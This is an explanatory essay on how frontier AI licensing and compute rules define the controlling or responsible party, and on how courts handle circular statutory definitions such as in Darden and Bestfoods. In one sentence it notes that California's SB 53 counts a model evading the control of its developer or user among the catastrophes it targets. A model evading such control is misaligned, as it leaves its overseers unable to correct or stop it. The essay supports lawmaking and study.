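# Who controls a frontier AI model? How licensing and compute rules define the responsible party

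## What must a law settle when it says who controls a frontier model?

A frontier model is a very capable general-purpose AI model, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Since 2023 governments have been writing rules for such models. Some rules require a company to publish its safety practices or report accidents, and several bills would forbid release until a public authority approves. Each rule has to apply to somebody, and the controlling party is the person or organisation that a regime holds responsible for a model, for the computing behind it, or for the company that runs it. This party is hard to identify because several companies are usually involved. One trains the model, another owns the machines, an investor pays for much of the work and votes its shares, and a customer may later alter the finished model.

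### Models, computing power and licences

No natural line separates a frontier model from an ordinary one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones on many tasks, so the models it covers change as better ones appear. Legislators who want a threshold that companies can apply themselves have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California kept that figure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53* (2025). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, above which a model is presumed to belong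 to the strictest class.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the practical advantages of using compute to define a frontier model. Compute is easy to measure and verify, it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and a developer can estimate it before training to learn whether the law will apply. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations, so increasingly dangerous models fall below a fixed compute threshold. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not rely on compute. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their skill at cyber operations,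 so a developer cannot determine on its own whether its model is covered.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often by someone other than its first developer. SB 53 adds the operations a developer uses for fine-tuning to those of the original training run. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for fine-tuning. *Legal Considerations* records that a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model itself only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

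A licensing regime bars anyone from carrying on an activity until an authority permits it. It is stricter than registration, which requires a company only to give its name, and disclosure, which requires it to publish documents that nobody has to approve. Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips, data centres and cloud services it needs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for this approach. Frontier training takes large clusters of machines, which are easier to find than data or algorithms. Owners can withhold access to these machines, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied. The machines' output is also measurable. Supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board describes a scheme in which developers would notify an authority before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would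 check the notification before granting access to their machines. Such checks could support a licensing system for developers.

### Who holds a share of the control

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory, L, has annual revenue of $300 million and trains a model with 1.2 x 10^26 operations on chips rented from a cloud company, C. An investor, I, has revenue of $100 billion and holds 30% of L's votes. A foundation, N, appoints most of L's board. A firm, F, then fine-tunes the model with a further 2 x 10^25 operations.

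| Party | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | The processors | C |
| Data-centre operator | The site, power and network that the processors need | C |
| Cloud customer | The choice of what the rented chips compute | L, and F if it rents chips too |
| Trainer | The decision to train, and the method | L; F for the added training |
| Holder of the weights | A copy of the finished model | L; F if L hands over a copy |
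| Deployer | The service that reaches users | L; F for its own version |
| Parent company | Power over the company's decisions | Perhaps N, perhaps I |
| Investor | Shares, with whatever rights come with them | I |

Real companies fill several of these rows at once. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted in *Governing Through the Cloud* that leading AI firms either ran their own data centres or had close partnerships with companies that did, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. They therefore define compute providers to include companies, such as Meta, that supply computing mainly to themselves. Otherwise, L could buy C, relabel its rental as internal use, and escape any rule that depends on a cloud company having a customer.

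Lawmakers have not agreed on which parties should have duties. SB 1047 would have put duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on developers alone. The EU's rules apply to model providers, with light duties for those who fine-tune the models.

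### Three meanings of control

Part of the difficulty is that "control" has several meanings. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, which refers to control over companies but doesn't explain what counts as control. A few lines later, the Act also uses the word about models, listing a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. A third usage, common in compute governance, refers to control over chips.

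Control over a model is the power to change it, copy it or stop it, and different parties can hold different powers. L has all three over the copy it keeps. C can stop a training run by cutting off the machines but can't readily change what the model has learned. F's control depends on how it fine-tunes the model. If L runs the fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights, L can withdraw F's version at any time. If F has its own copy, L can terminate the contract and sue, but it can't shut the copy down itself. Some proposals focus on the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would make covered companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they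 could shut down a model "under their control". A regulator might want to know whether F's copy is under L's control, but that wording presupposes the answer.

A law can also hold a developer responsible for a copy of a model that the developer no longer controls. If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and the theft results in death or injury, SB 53 treats this as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. Although the intruder can now run the copy, the duty stays with the developer because it trained the model. It would be strange for a law to release a company from its duties when its security failed.

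Control over a company is power over the people who make its decisions. It can come from votes, rights to appoint directors, or contracts that the company cannot do without. I's 30% is short of a majority, but it may be enough to decide shareholder votes if the other 70% belongs to thousands of small holders who seldom vote. N may own no shares and still choose the directors who hire and dismiss L's chief executive. C might have more influence than either if L has nowhere else to rent chips. If control means more than half the votes, neither I nor N has it. N has it if the test is appointing most of the board, and I has it if a quarter of the votes is enough. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act tries to cover these channels by listing them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the Act would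 prohibit interlocking boards, cross-holdings of shares and exclusive bundling deals.

Control over computing power is divided between C, which owns the chips, and L, the customer that decides what they do. C can refuse L or cut it off. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider could probably tell from its billing records and basic technical data whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it has used. Without access to L's code and data, however, C could not confirm what data L trained on or whether L ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues therefore assign providers four roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying who customers are and what they do, and in some cases enforcing rules, for instance by refusing a customer that lacks a licence. These roles would add to developers' duties, not replace them. There is good reason to keep the developers'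 duties, because C can turn away an unlicensed laboratory but sees too little to answer for what a licensed one has built. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes a practical limit on controls at the provider, which is that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

### What turns on the choice

How a law defines control most visibly affects who needs permission. A flat prohibition doesn't have to identify a controlling party. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a rule that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy a superintelligent system, so anyone who tries is in breach. A licensing law, however, must identify who has to apply. In the example, L is the obvious applicant for the original model, but F's version took 1.4 x 10^26 operations if the whole history counts and 2 x 10^25 if only F's own work does. With a threshold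 of 10^26, F is a frontier developer only if the whole history counts, and is otherwise treated as an ordinary software firm. F's work would also have fallen short under SB 1047's separate test.

Control over a company starts to matter when a law measures revenue, because many rules exempt small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Such a statute has to define which companies count as part of a developer. SB 53 combines a model test with a company test. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. L on its own has $300 million and is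 not large. If I's stake amounts to control, the total is $100.3 billion and L is large, even though L's model, staff and finances are the same. If N controls L, the revenue of N and any other company it controls would also count.

Under the Act, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only a large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and only a large one faces the Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. So whether L can be fined can depend on the revenue of its shareholder I, which trained nothing and pays none of the fine. A $1 million fine is a third of one per cent of L's revenue and a thousandth of one per cent of I's. If legislators want the penalty to deter I, they have to make I liable as well as count its revenue.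 Prison terms also raise the question of who is liable, because only a human being can serve one. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison for persons and a "corporate death penalty" for entities.

Who must be vetted is a separate question. Heim and colleagues describe a scheme, begun under Executive Order 14110, that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. In that scheme, C examines L. An authority worried about who stands behind L would have to examine I and N instead, and a rule about access to the model might reach individual users. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that barred non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. A single regime can sensibly give different answers to these questions,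 provided that its drafters notice the questions are separate.

### How far licensing exists in late 2026

No American statute in force requires a general licence to train or release a frontier model. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) describes federal measures as largely voluntary and the mandatory proposals in Congress as not yet law. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A clause in the order provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argue that the result is still a licensing system, though the administration has not published the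 framework.

The states with frontier AI laws have chosen disclosure, registration and audit. California's Act has applied since January 2026. New York requires large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act, in CSIS's summary, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, manage their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The summary does not list a permit requirement. China may be the exception. The James Madison Institute, an advocacy group arguing against pre-release vetting in the United States, says that Beijing turned a registration process into a licensing regime and can veto the AI products its citizens use. Even on that account, the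 veto applies to what reaches the public, not to training.

Some bills would create real licensing. The one from Sanders and Casar would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, but it is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in the week before 4 December, would require approval before any advanced model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what form their AI legislation will take. Jayapal's framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, would make companies worth $1 billion or more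 obtain a charter from Congress, and smaller ones a charter from a new federal authority. It would also forbid a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. The framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast points out, so it is unclear whether C would need a charter to rent its chips to L.

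## When is a legal definition circular, and what do courts do with one that is?

Jayapal's framework leaves "AI company" undefined, which any reader can see. The problem is harder to notice when a law defines a term in a way that leads back to the term itself, which logicians call a circular definition. Suppose a licensing Act applies to "controllers", defines a controller as anyone who needs a licence, and forty pages later requires controllers to have licences. Laboratory L could read the whole Act and still not know whether to apply. Some circular definitions are usable, though, and a definition can fail to identify anyone without being circular.

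### Five patterns

A plain tautology defines a term by repeating it or using another form of it. For example, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 defined "employee", in the relevant part, as "any employee". Justice Souter cited that definition in *Nationwide v. Darden*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision about a similar definition.

Two terms form a loop when each is defined by the other, as "controller" and "needs a licence" are in the imaginary Act. Each definition looks informative when read alone. *When are circular definitions a problem*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives an everyday example in which a landlord explains that a big dog is any dog that isn't small and a small dog is any dog that isn't big.

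Some legal definitions form a chain, in which each term is defined by another until one is left undefined. An Act might define a controller as a developer, and a developer as a person who directs a model's training, without defining "directs". Strictly speaking, this isn't circular. Most statutes contain such chains, because every definition uses words that could themselves be defined. Whether people can apply the definition depends on how far they already agree on what the undefined word means.

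A recursive definition uses the term it defines, but it starts from a case that can be decided without that term. For example, a person's ancestors are their parents and the parents of any of their ancestors. Rules about corporate groups often need this form because companies own companies that own other companies.

A state can settle who the responsible party is by officially designating one. The nuclear liability treaties, for instance, define the operator of a plant as the person whom the state has designated or recognised as its operator. The definition repeats the word "operator", but a reader can still apply it just by finding out whom the state named.

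| Pattern | Example | Can L apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | A controller is any controller | Only if "controller" already has a meaning outside the Act |
| Loop | A controller is anyone who needs a licence, and controllers need licences | No |
| Chain to an undefined word | A controller is a developer, and a developer is anyone who directs training | In clear cases; a court must settle the others |
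| Recursion | A controller is anyone who trained a model above 10^26 operations, or who holds most of the votes in a controller | Yes, step by step |
| Designation | A controller is anyone whom the agency names | Yes, once the agency has acted |

### What a loop leaves open

The example has five parties: L, which trained the model; the cloud company C; the investor I; the foundation N; and F, the firm that fine-tuned L's model. Each either is or isn't a controller, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible sets of controllers. Under the imaginary Act, every controller needs a licence, and everyone who needs a licence is a controller.

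Both statements hold whenever the controllers are the same people as those who need licences. That group could be nobody, all five, L alone, C and N together, or any other combination of the five. The Act requires the two lists to match but does not determine who is on them.

Logicians show that a set of statements does not fix what a term applies to by describing two situations in which all the statements are true and all the other facts are the same, but the term applies to different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) attributes this method to Padoa, who published it in 1900. Here, the facts about training, chips and shares are the same in both situations, but nobody is a controller in one and everybody is a controller in the other. In a real dispute, L would deny that it was a controller because it needed no licence, the agency would reply that L needed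 a licence because it was a controller, and both positions would be consistent with the Act.

According to the LessWrong essay, the fault in such cases is redundancy, and circularity by itself is harmless. For example, if x = 2y and y = x + 1, each variable depends on the other, yet only x = −2 and y = −1 satisfy both equations. If the second equation is instead y = x/2, it repeats the first, and x can be any number. The two halves of the controller loop are redundant in the same way, so a legislature can repair the loop by adding information, without having to remove every repeated word.

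The missing information is an outside criterion, a test that people can apply without using any of the Act's defined terms. Suppose the Act makes a person a controller if it has itself trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if it holds most of the votes in a controller. Suppose I has raised its stake in L from 30% to 60%, and a holding company, H, has 70% of the votes in I. The set of controllers then grows as follows.

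| Step | Who joins | Reason | Controllers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | It trained a model with 1.2 x 10^26 operations | L |
| 2 | I | It holds 60% of the votes in L | L, I |
| 3 | H | It holds 70% of the votes in I | L, I, H |
| 4 | Nobody | Nobody holds most of the votes in H | L, I, H |

The rule excludes F because F's own work came to only 2 x 10^25 operations, and C because it ran the machines without training anything. It also excludes N, even though N appoints most of L's board, because the rule is based on votes. Legislators who want to include N need to add a criterion, such as the power to appoint most of the directors. If entity I had kept its original 30%, the process would have stopped with L.

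Small changes in wording can change who is covered. If the Act covered anyone who trained such a model "or holds most of the votes in someone who did", it would include L and I but miss H, which holds no votes in L. I's owners could escape any such rule by keeping one more company between themselves and the laboratory, but this would not work against the recursive version.

The recursive version has a small gap. Suppose two companies, P and Q, each hold most of the votes in the other and have no connection to L. The rule is consistent with both being controllers, because each would then qualify through its votes in the other, but it is also consistent with neither being one. The original loop left everyone's status open in the same way. The steps in the table never reach P or Q, so a careful drafter would provide that nobody is a controller unless the steps lead to them from a company that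 trained a model.

### The tracing test

These examples suggest a test for any statute, bill or treaty. The reader looks up the definition of the term that names the responsible party, then the definition of each word in it on which somebody's status depends, and continues until every path stops. A path can stop at an outside criterion, a designation, an undefined word, or a term already met on that path. If every path returns to a term already met, the definition is a tautology or a loop. If one path returns but an alternative reaches an outside criterion or a designation, the definition is recursive, because the alternative supplies a first case.

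The drafter must join the path to the others with "or" so that it is a real alternative. Suppose the Act covers anyone who trained a model above 10^26 operations *and* needs a licence, and requires a licence from everyone it covers. The criterion now excludes C, I, N and F, none of which trained such a model. L's status is still open, because L is covered if it needs a licence and needs a licence if it is covered. Joining an outside criterion with "and" therefore only limits who can be a controller, while "or" would ensure that somebody is one.

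An outside criterion can still be hard to apply. L may dispute how many operations its training took, or who holds the votes behind a nominee, but these are questions of fact that records or expert witnesses can settle. When a path ends in an undefined word, both sides may agree on every fact and still need a judge to decide what the word means.

### Can a circular definition mean anything?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers traditionally require a definition to meet two conditions. It must be conservative, which means that nobody can use it to prove anything new about other matters, such as that Mercury is larger than Venus. It must also make the defined term eliminable, so that a reader can replace any sentence containing the term with an equivalent sentence that does not. Circular definitions are traditionally banned because keeping the defined term out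 of the defining words is the easiest way to meet both conditions. The controller loop is conservative, since it proves nothing, but it does not make "controller" eliminable. Replacing "L is a controller" with its definition gives "L needs a licence", and replacing that gives "L is a controller" again.

The traditional ban on circular definitions does not extend to recursive ones. In arithmetic, for example, 2^0 is defined as 1, and each later power of 2 as twice the one before. To find 2^3, a reader works back to 2^0 and then forward to 8. The encyclopedia calls the circularity of such definitions "entirely on the surface", because mathematicians can prove that an equivalent definition exists without it. A drafter could likewise replace the recursive controller rule with a longer one that means the same. It would cover whoever trained the model, whoever holds most of the votes in that company,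 whoever holds most of the votes in the holder, and so on until no companies are left on the register.

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap went further in *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993). *Truth and Circular Definitions*, Orilia and Varzi's review of the book, summarizes its basic thesis as the claim that many central concepts are inherently circular and that the standard theory of definition cannot fully explain them. The encyclopedia entry, which Gupta wrote with Stephen Mackereth, illustrates the idea with an invented property, G. Something has G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and has G, or if it is Aristotle and does not have G. Nobody can rewrite this definition without the circle, but it still settles most cases. Socrates has G, and everyone other than the three named philosophers lacks it. Plato can consistently be assumed either to have G or to lack it, while both assumptions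 about Aristotle lead to a contradiction.

The revision theory turns this reasoning into a procedure. We guess which things have G, apply the definition to that guess, and then keep applying it to each result. If the first guess is that everything has G, the definition gives Socrates and Plato, then Socrates, Plato and Aristotle, then Socrates and Plato again. If the first guess is Xenocrates alone, it gives Socrates and Aristotle, then Socrates, then Socrates and Aristotle again. After the first step, the results always include Socrates and never Xenocrates, so the definition settles those two cases. Plato's status depends on the first guess, and Aristotle's keeps changing. In Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions*, this revision process gives a circular definition its content, and the paper deals with the simple case in which the process is finite. A legal register lists a finite number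 of companies, so legal examples are of this simple kind.

A law can have the same structure. Suppose two sister companies, A and B, trained a model together, and a statute makes each responsible unless the other is. The statute rules out both being responsible. It also rules out neither, since both would then be responsible. Exactly one must be responsible, so the definition excludes two of the four possibilities, which supports Gupta and Belnap's claim that a circular definition can have content. But each company can name the other, and a regulator can't fine one of them without knowing which is responsible. In the controller loop, as with Plato, whether a party counts as a controller depends on what one assumes at the start.

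One objection to the revision theory is that every real concept must have a sharp boundary between what it applies to and what it doesn't. The encyclopedia answers that "bald" has no sharp boundary but still has a meaning. That is a fair answer for ordinary speech, but a licensing law must make clear whether it covers each company that an authority might prosecute. The revision theory is also mainly meant to describe concepts that people already have, such as truth, whereas a legislature that coins the term "controller" can choose a non-circular definition.

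Legal philosophers have also asked whether words such as "owner" refer to anything apart from the rules that use them. In "Tû-Tû", first published in Danish in 1951, Alf Ross imagined a South Pacific tribe in which anyone who eats the chief's food, kills a totem animal or meets their own mother-in-law becomes tû-tû, and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. Ross argued that "tû-tû" refers to nothing, since the rules would work just as well if they required purification for these acts directly. He thought "ownership" was the same kind of word, connecting the ways of becoming an owner, such as buying or inheriting, with the consequences, such as the right to sell.

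Even on this view, the word is useful because it reduces the number of rules a statute needs. If there are three ways to become a controller and four duties that controllers have, a statute without the word needs twelve rules to connect each way with each duty. With the word it needs seven, three to define who is a controller and four to set out the duties. Critics reply that Ross was wrong to call such words empty, and that these words do more to organise legal knowledge than he allowed. A drafter can use his method of deletion without taking a side. Deleting "controller" from the recursive rule leaves a rule that still connects training and votes with the duty to hold a licence, while deleting it from the loop leaves only the statement that whoever needs a licence needs a licence.

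H.L.A. Hart objected to defining legal words one at a time. The essay *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)* describes his method as explaining a whole sentence in which the word occurs, either by finding an equivalent sentence without the word or by stating the conditions under which the sentence is true. On this approach, the useful question is when "L is the controller of this model" is true, rather than what a controller is. The answer will mention a statute and the facts that satisfy it. Ross and Hart both accept that a legal term may have its meaning only within a system of rules, but neither provides a defence of circular definitions, which state no conditions for applying the term.

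Hart's later work also answers a possible objection to designation, that it leads to an infinite regress. An agency can name the controller only because a statute gives it the power, and the statute is valid only because of some further rule. According to Gardner, in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, Hart held that rules belong to a legal system because they meet the conditions in an ultimate "rule of recognition". This rule is a custom that officials, mainly judges, create by acting on it, and no legislature enacts it. The chain of authority therefore ends in what officials do, and L can rely on a designation without settling where law comes from.

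### The insurance agent: *Nationwide v. Darden*

Courts can't declare a question unanswerable because a definition is circular. *Darden* concerned the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which protects pension rights and allowed a "participant" in a pension plan to sue. The statute defined a participant, in the relevant part, as an employee or former employee, and an employee as "any individual employed by an employer". The definition of "employee" therefore relied on other forms of the word "employ".

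Robert Darden ran an insurance agency from 1962 to 1980 under contracts with Nationwide Mutual Insurance. He promised to sell only Nationwide's policies, and Nationwide paid him commissions and enrolled him in its retirement scheme. He would lose the retirement benefits if he sold for competitors within a year of leaving and within 25 miles of his old business. Nationwide ended the relationship in November 1980, and a month later Darden was selling competitors' policies from the same office. When Nationwide refused to pay the benefits, he sued under ERISA, which protected him only if he had been an employee.

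The trial court ruled that Darden had been an independent contractor. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit agreed that he would probably not count as an employee under the traditional legal test, but thought that test too narrow for the purposes of ERISA. It ruled for him under a test of its own, which asked whether he reasonably expected to receive benefits, relied on that expectation, and lacked the bargaining power to remove the forfeiture clause.

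The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in 1992. Souter wrote that the statutory definition "is completely circular, and explains nothing". The Court then relied on a presumption from an earlier case that when a statute uses "employee" without a helpful definition, Congress meant the definition in the common law of agency, unless it clearly indicated otherwise. That law is the body of court decisions on when one person works under another's direction. *Weary v. Cochran, et al*, a 2004 federal appeals decision, quotes the common-law test, in which the main consideration is the hiring party's right to control the manner and means of the work. Other factors include the skill required, who supplies the tools, where the work takes place and how long the relationship lasts. The parties in *Weary* agreed that another listed factor, whether the hiring party is in business, was unhelpful because almost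 every hiring party is in business.

The common-law test that the Court used in place of the circular definition depends on the word "control", which is also undefined. The test was still an improvement, because many earlier decisions show how judges have applied that word to workers. A circular definition in a statute is often less empty than one in logic, because a logical symbol has only the meaning its definition gives it, while a statutory word may already have a meaning that a court can find. "Employee" had one before Congress used it, but a newly coined term such as "covered controller" would have no such history.

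Souter also found that the test the Fourth Circuit used to fill in ERISA's circular definition of "employee" was itself "infected with circularity". The appeals court had ignored the forfeiture clause when it asked what Darden expected, because it reasoned that ERISA was meant to outlaw such clauses. But ERISA outlaws them only for employees. Darden's expectation of benefits was therefore reasonable only if he was legally entitled to them, which depended on whether he was an employee, the question before the court. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether he was one.

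### The chemical plant: *United States v. Bestfoods*

*Bestfoods* (1998) concerned a parent company, so it comes closer to the question of whether I or N should answer for what L does. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA) makes the "owner or operator" of a polluting facility pay for its cleanup. Congress defined the phrase as "any person owning or operating" the facility. In the opinion, as published by FindLaw, the Court called this definition a tautology and said it had taken the case because of "this bit of circularity". Under the tracing test, "operator" leads only to the word "operating".

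The facility was a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, whose first owner began polluting the soil and groundwater in 1957. In 1965 CPC International created a wholly owned subsidiary, Ott II, to buy the business. Ott II kept the old managers and continued to pollute. Several of its officers and directors also held positions at CPC. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the next owner went bankrupt in 1977, after which state officials found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste. The federal cleanup plan called for spending well into the tens of millions of dollars. The government sued CPC and four others in 1989. By then Ott II no longer existed, so it mattered a great deal whether CPC, its former parent, had been an operator.

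The trial court held CPC liable in 1991, mainly because CPC had chosen Ott II's directors and filled its senior posts with CPC officials. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed by seven votes to six in 1997. It accepted that a parent might operate a plant in place of its subsidiary, or alongside it as a joint venturer, but recognized no other way for a parent to be an operator. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches.

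It separated two ways in which a parent company can become liable. In the first, the subsidiary is the operator, and the parent is liable only if a court disregards the legal separation between the companies ("pierces the corporate veil"). Courts do this rarely, most notably when a shareholder has used the company to commit fraud. Owning the subsidiary and choosing its board are not enough. In the second, the parent is an operator because of its own conduct, so the court doesn't need to pierce the veil. The question is then whether the parent operated the facility, and the trial court had erred by asking instead whether the parent controlled the subsidiary.

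The Court took the ordinary meaning of "operate", which is to direct the workings of a facility, manage it or conduct its affairs. It then narrowed this meaning to fit the statute's purpose. An operator must manage, direct or conduct operations related to the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste, or decisions about compliance with environmental rules. An operator need not own the facility, so a saboteur who slipped in at night to release its poisons would also qualify.

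Courts generally presume that directors who sit on the boards of both parent and subsidiary are "wearing their 'subsidiary hats'" when they act for the subsidiary. That presumption can fail if a joint officer runs the plant on the parent's behalf, or if someone with no position at the subsidiary does so. There was some evidence of the latter, because G.R.D. Williams, an official of CPC alone, had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. The Court thought this enough to reopen the question, and sent the case back without answering it.

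Under the *Bestfoods* rule, shareholder I would not be an operator of L's training runs just because it held 60% of L's votes and chose its directors. It would probably become one if it sent its own engineers, who held no post at L, to decide which safety tests a model had to pass before release. N could appoint the whole board without becoming an operator. A legislature might not want that result if it means to cover shareholders that could have intervened and chose not to.

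### The cost of leaving the gap to judges

Leaving part of the definition to courts can make sense. Judges see the facts of each company, and the rule in *Bestfoods* distinguishes passive owners from active ones better than a fixed percentage of shares could. Companies can also learn from a precise test what to avoid, as N can from the rule about votes.

The main problem with a circular definition is delay. Congress enacted CERCLA in 1980, and the Supreme Court explained "operator" eighteen years later. Venable (1998), a law firm writing a few months after the decision, reported that federal courts had reached "radically different conclusions" about parent companies. Some required strict proof that the corporate veil should be pierced, some applied a weaker version of that test, and some looked at the parent's relationship with the facility. For the same conduct, a company could owe nothing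 in one part of the country and millions in another. Such a delay would be more harmful under an AI licensing law, because a company must know before it trains or releases a model whether it needs permission, and the model may be obsolete before the appeals end.

A Supreme Court decision doesn't always settle what a circular definition means. Twelve years after *Darden*, in *Raymond B. Yates, M.D., P.C. Profit Sharing Plan v. Hendon* (2004), the Court returned to ERISA's definition and decided that "working owners" of a business could be employees. Justice Thomas, concurring, complained that the majority had not clearly defined who the working owners were. *Bestfoods* has been more durable. In an opinion published by the Environmental Law Reporter, an appeals court quoted the statutory definition of an operator and then turned, "more helpfully", to the Supreme Court's.

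Congress may also disagree with a court's interpretation. In the 1940s the Court interpreted "employee" in two other statutes based on the harm each law was meant to correct, and Congress responded by amending both. Souter took those amendments as a reason to prefer the common-law meaning.

### Agencies after *Loper Bright*

Legislators often expect an agency to fill the gaps in a statute, and until 2024 American courts gave agencies considerable freedom to do so. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, a court accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judge would have read it differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* lists three assumptions behind the doctrine: that ambiguity shows Congress decided to delegate the question to the agency, that agencies know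 more than judges about the statutes they administer, and that agencies are politically accountable. On the first assumption, a circular definition left the agency to decide what the term meant. The Court did not test this idea in *Darden*, because neither side argued that the Court owed deference to a Labor Department letter on the subject.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing businesses had challenged a rule that made them bear certain costs, arguing that the statute did not authorise it. The Court held that judges must use independent judgment to decide whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer to the agency merely because the statute is ambiguous. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that even an impenetrable statute has "a single, best meaning", fixed at enactment, which courts must find. *A New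 Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) describes the standard as de novo review, in which the court decides the question afresh. Mulvey was lead counsel for the challengers, so the article is not neutral.

This instruction is awkward to apply to a circular definition. The controller loop is consistent with 32 different answers for five parties, and nothing in its logic makes one of them best. A judge would have to look outside the definition, as the Court did with agency law in *Darden* and the dictionary in *Bestfoods*. There are plenty of sources on "control" of a company but few decided cases on control of model weights, so the judge would largely have to construct the best meaning. An agency's earlier guidance might persuade the judge but could not bind the court, and companies that had relied on it would be at legal risk.

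Congress can still let an agency define a term if it does so openly. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) quotes the passage in which the Court preserved statutes that "expressly delegate" authority to define a particular term. The Court also preserved statutes that let an agency "fill up the details" of a scheme, or that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges must respect such delegations within constitutional limits. A statute that defined a controller as "a person who controls a frontier model" would leave the courts to decide what "controls" means. If it added "as the agency defines control by rule", the agency could define control by a share of votes or a list of powers, and could revise the definition as companies changed their structures. Until the agency issued the rule, L would still not know whether to apply for a licence.

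## Whom do the laws of California, New York and Illinois make responsible?

California and New York identify the responsible party in almost the same words, because New York modelled its present definitions on California's SB 53. Both states put some duties on every "frontier developer" and further duties on a "large frontier developer". Under the tracing test, the most important paths in these definitions end at a count of arithmetic operations or a sum of money, but one path ends at the word "controlling", which neither set of definitions explains.

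### The chain of definitions in SB 53

The table follows the definitions in SB 53, as the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces them.

| Term | What the definition relies on | Where the path stops |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer, its affiliates and their combined revenue | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year |
| Frontier developer | A person who trained a frontier model or initiated its training | The undefined words "person" and "initiated" |
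| Frontier model | A foundation model and the compute used to train it | More than 10^26 operations |
| Foundation model | Broad training data, general output and many possible tasks | Ordinary words, which plainly fit a general-purpose chatbot |
| Affiliate | One person controlling another, or both under common control | The undefined word "controlling" |

Laboratory L is a frontier developer under any reading of "controlling" because it trained a general-purpose model with 1.2 x 10^26 operations, a figure it can check in its own records. The definition also includes a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute, so the Act covered L from the first day of the run if L already planned to pass 10^26. A laboratory that planned 9 x 10^25 operations would become a frontier developer when it decided to extend the run past 10^26.

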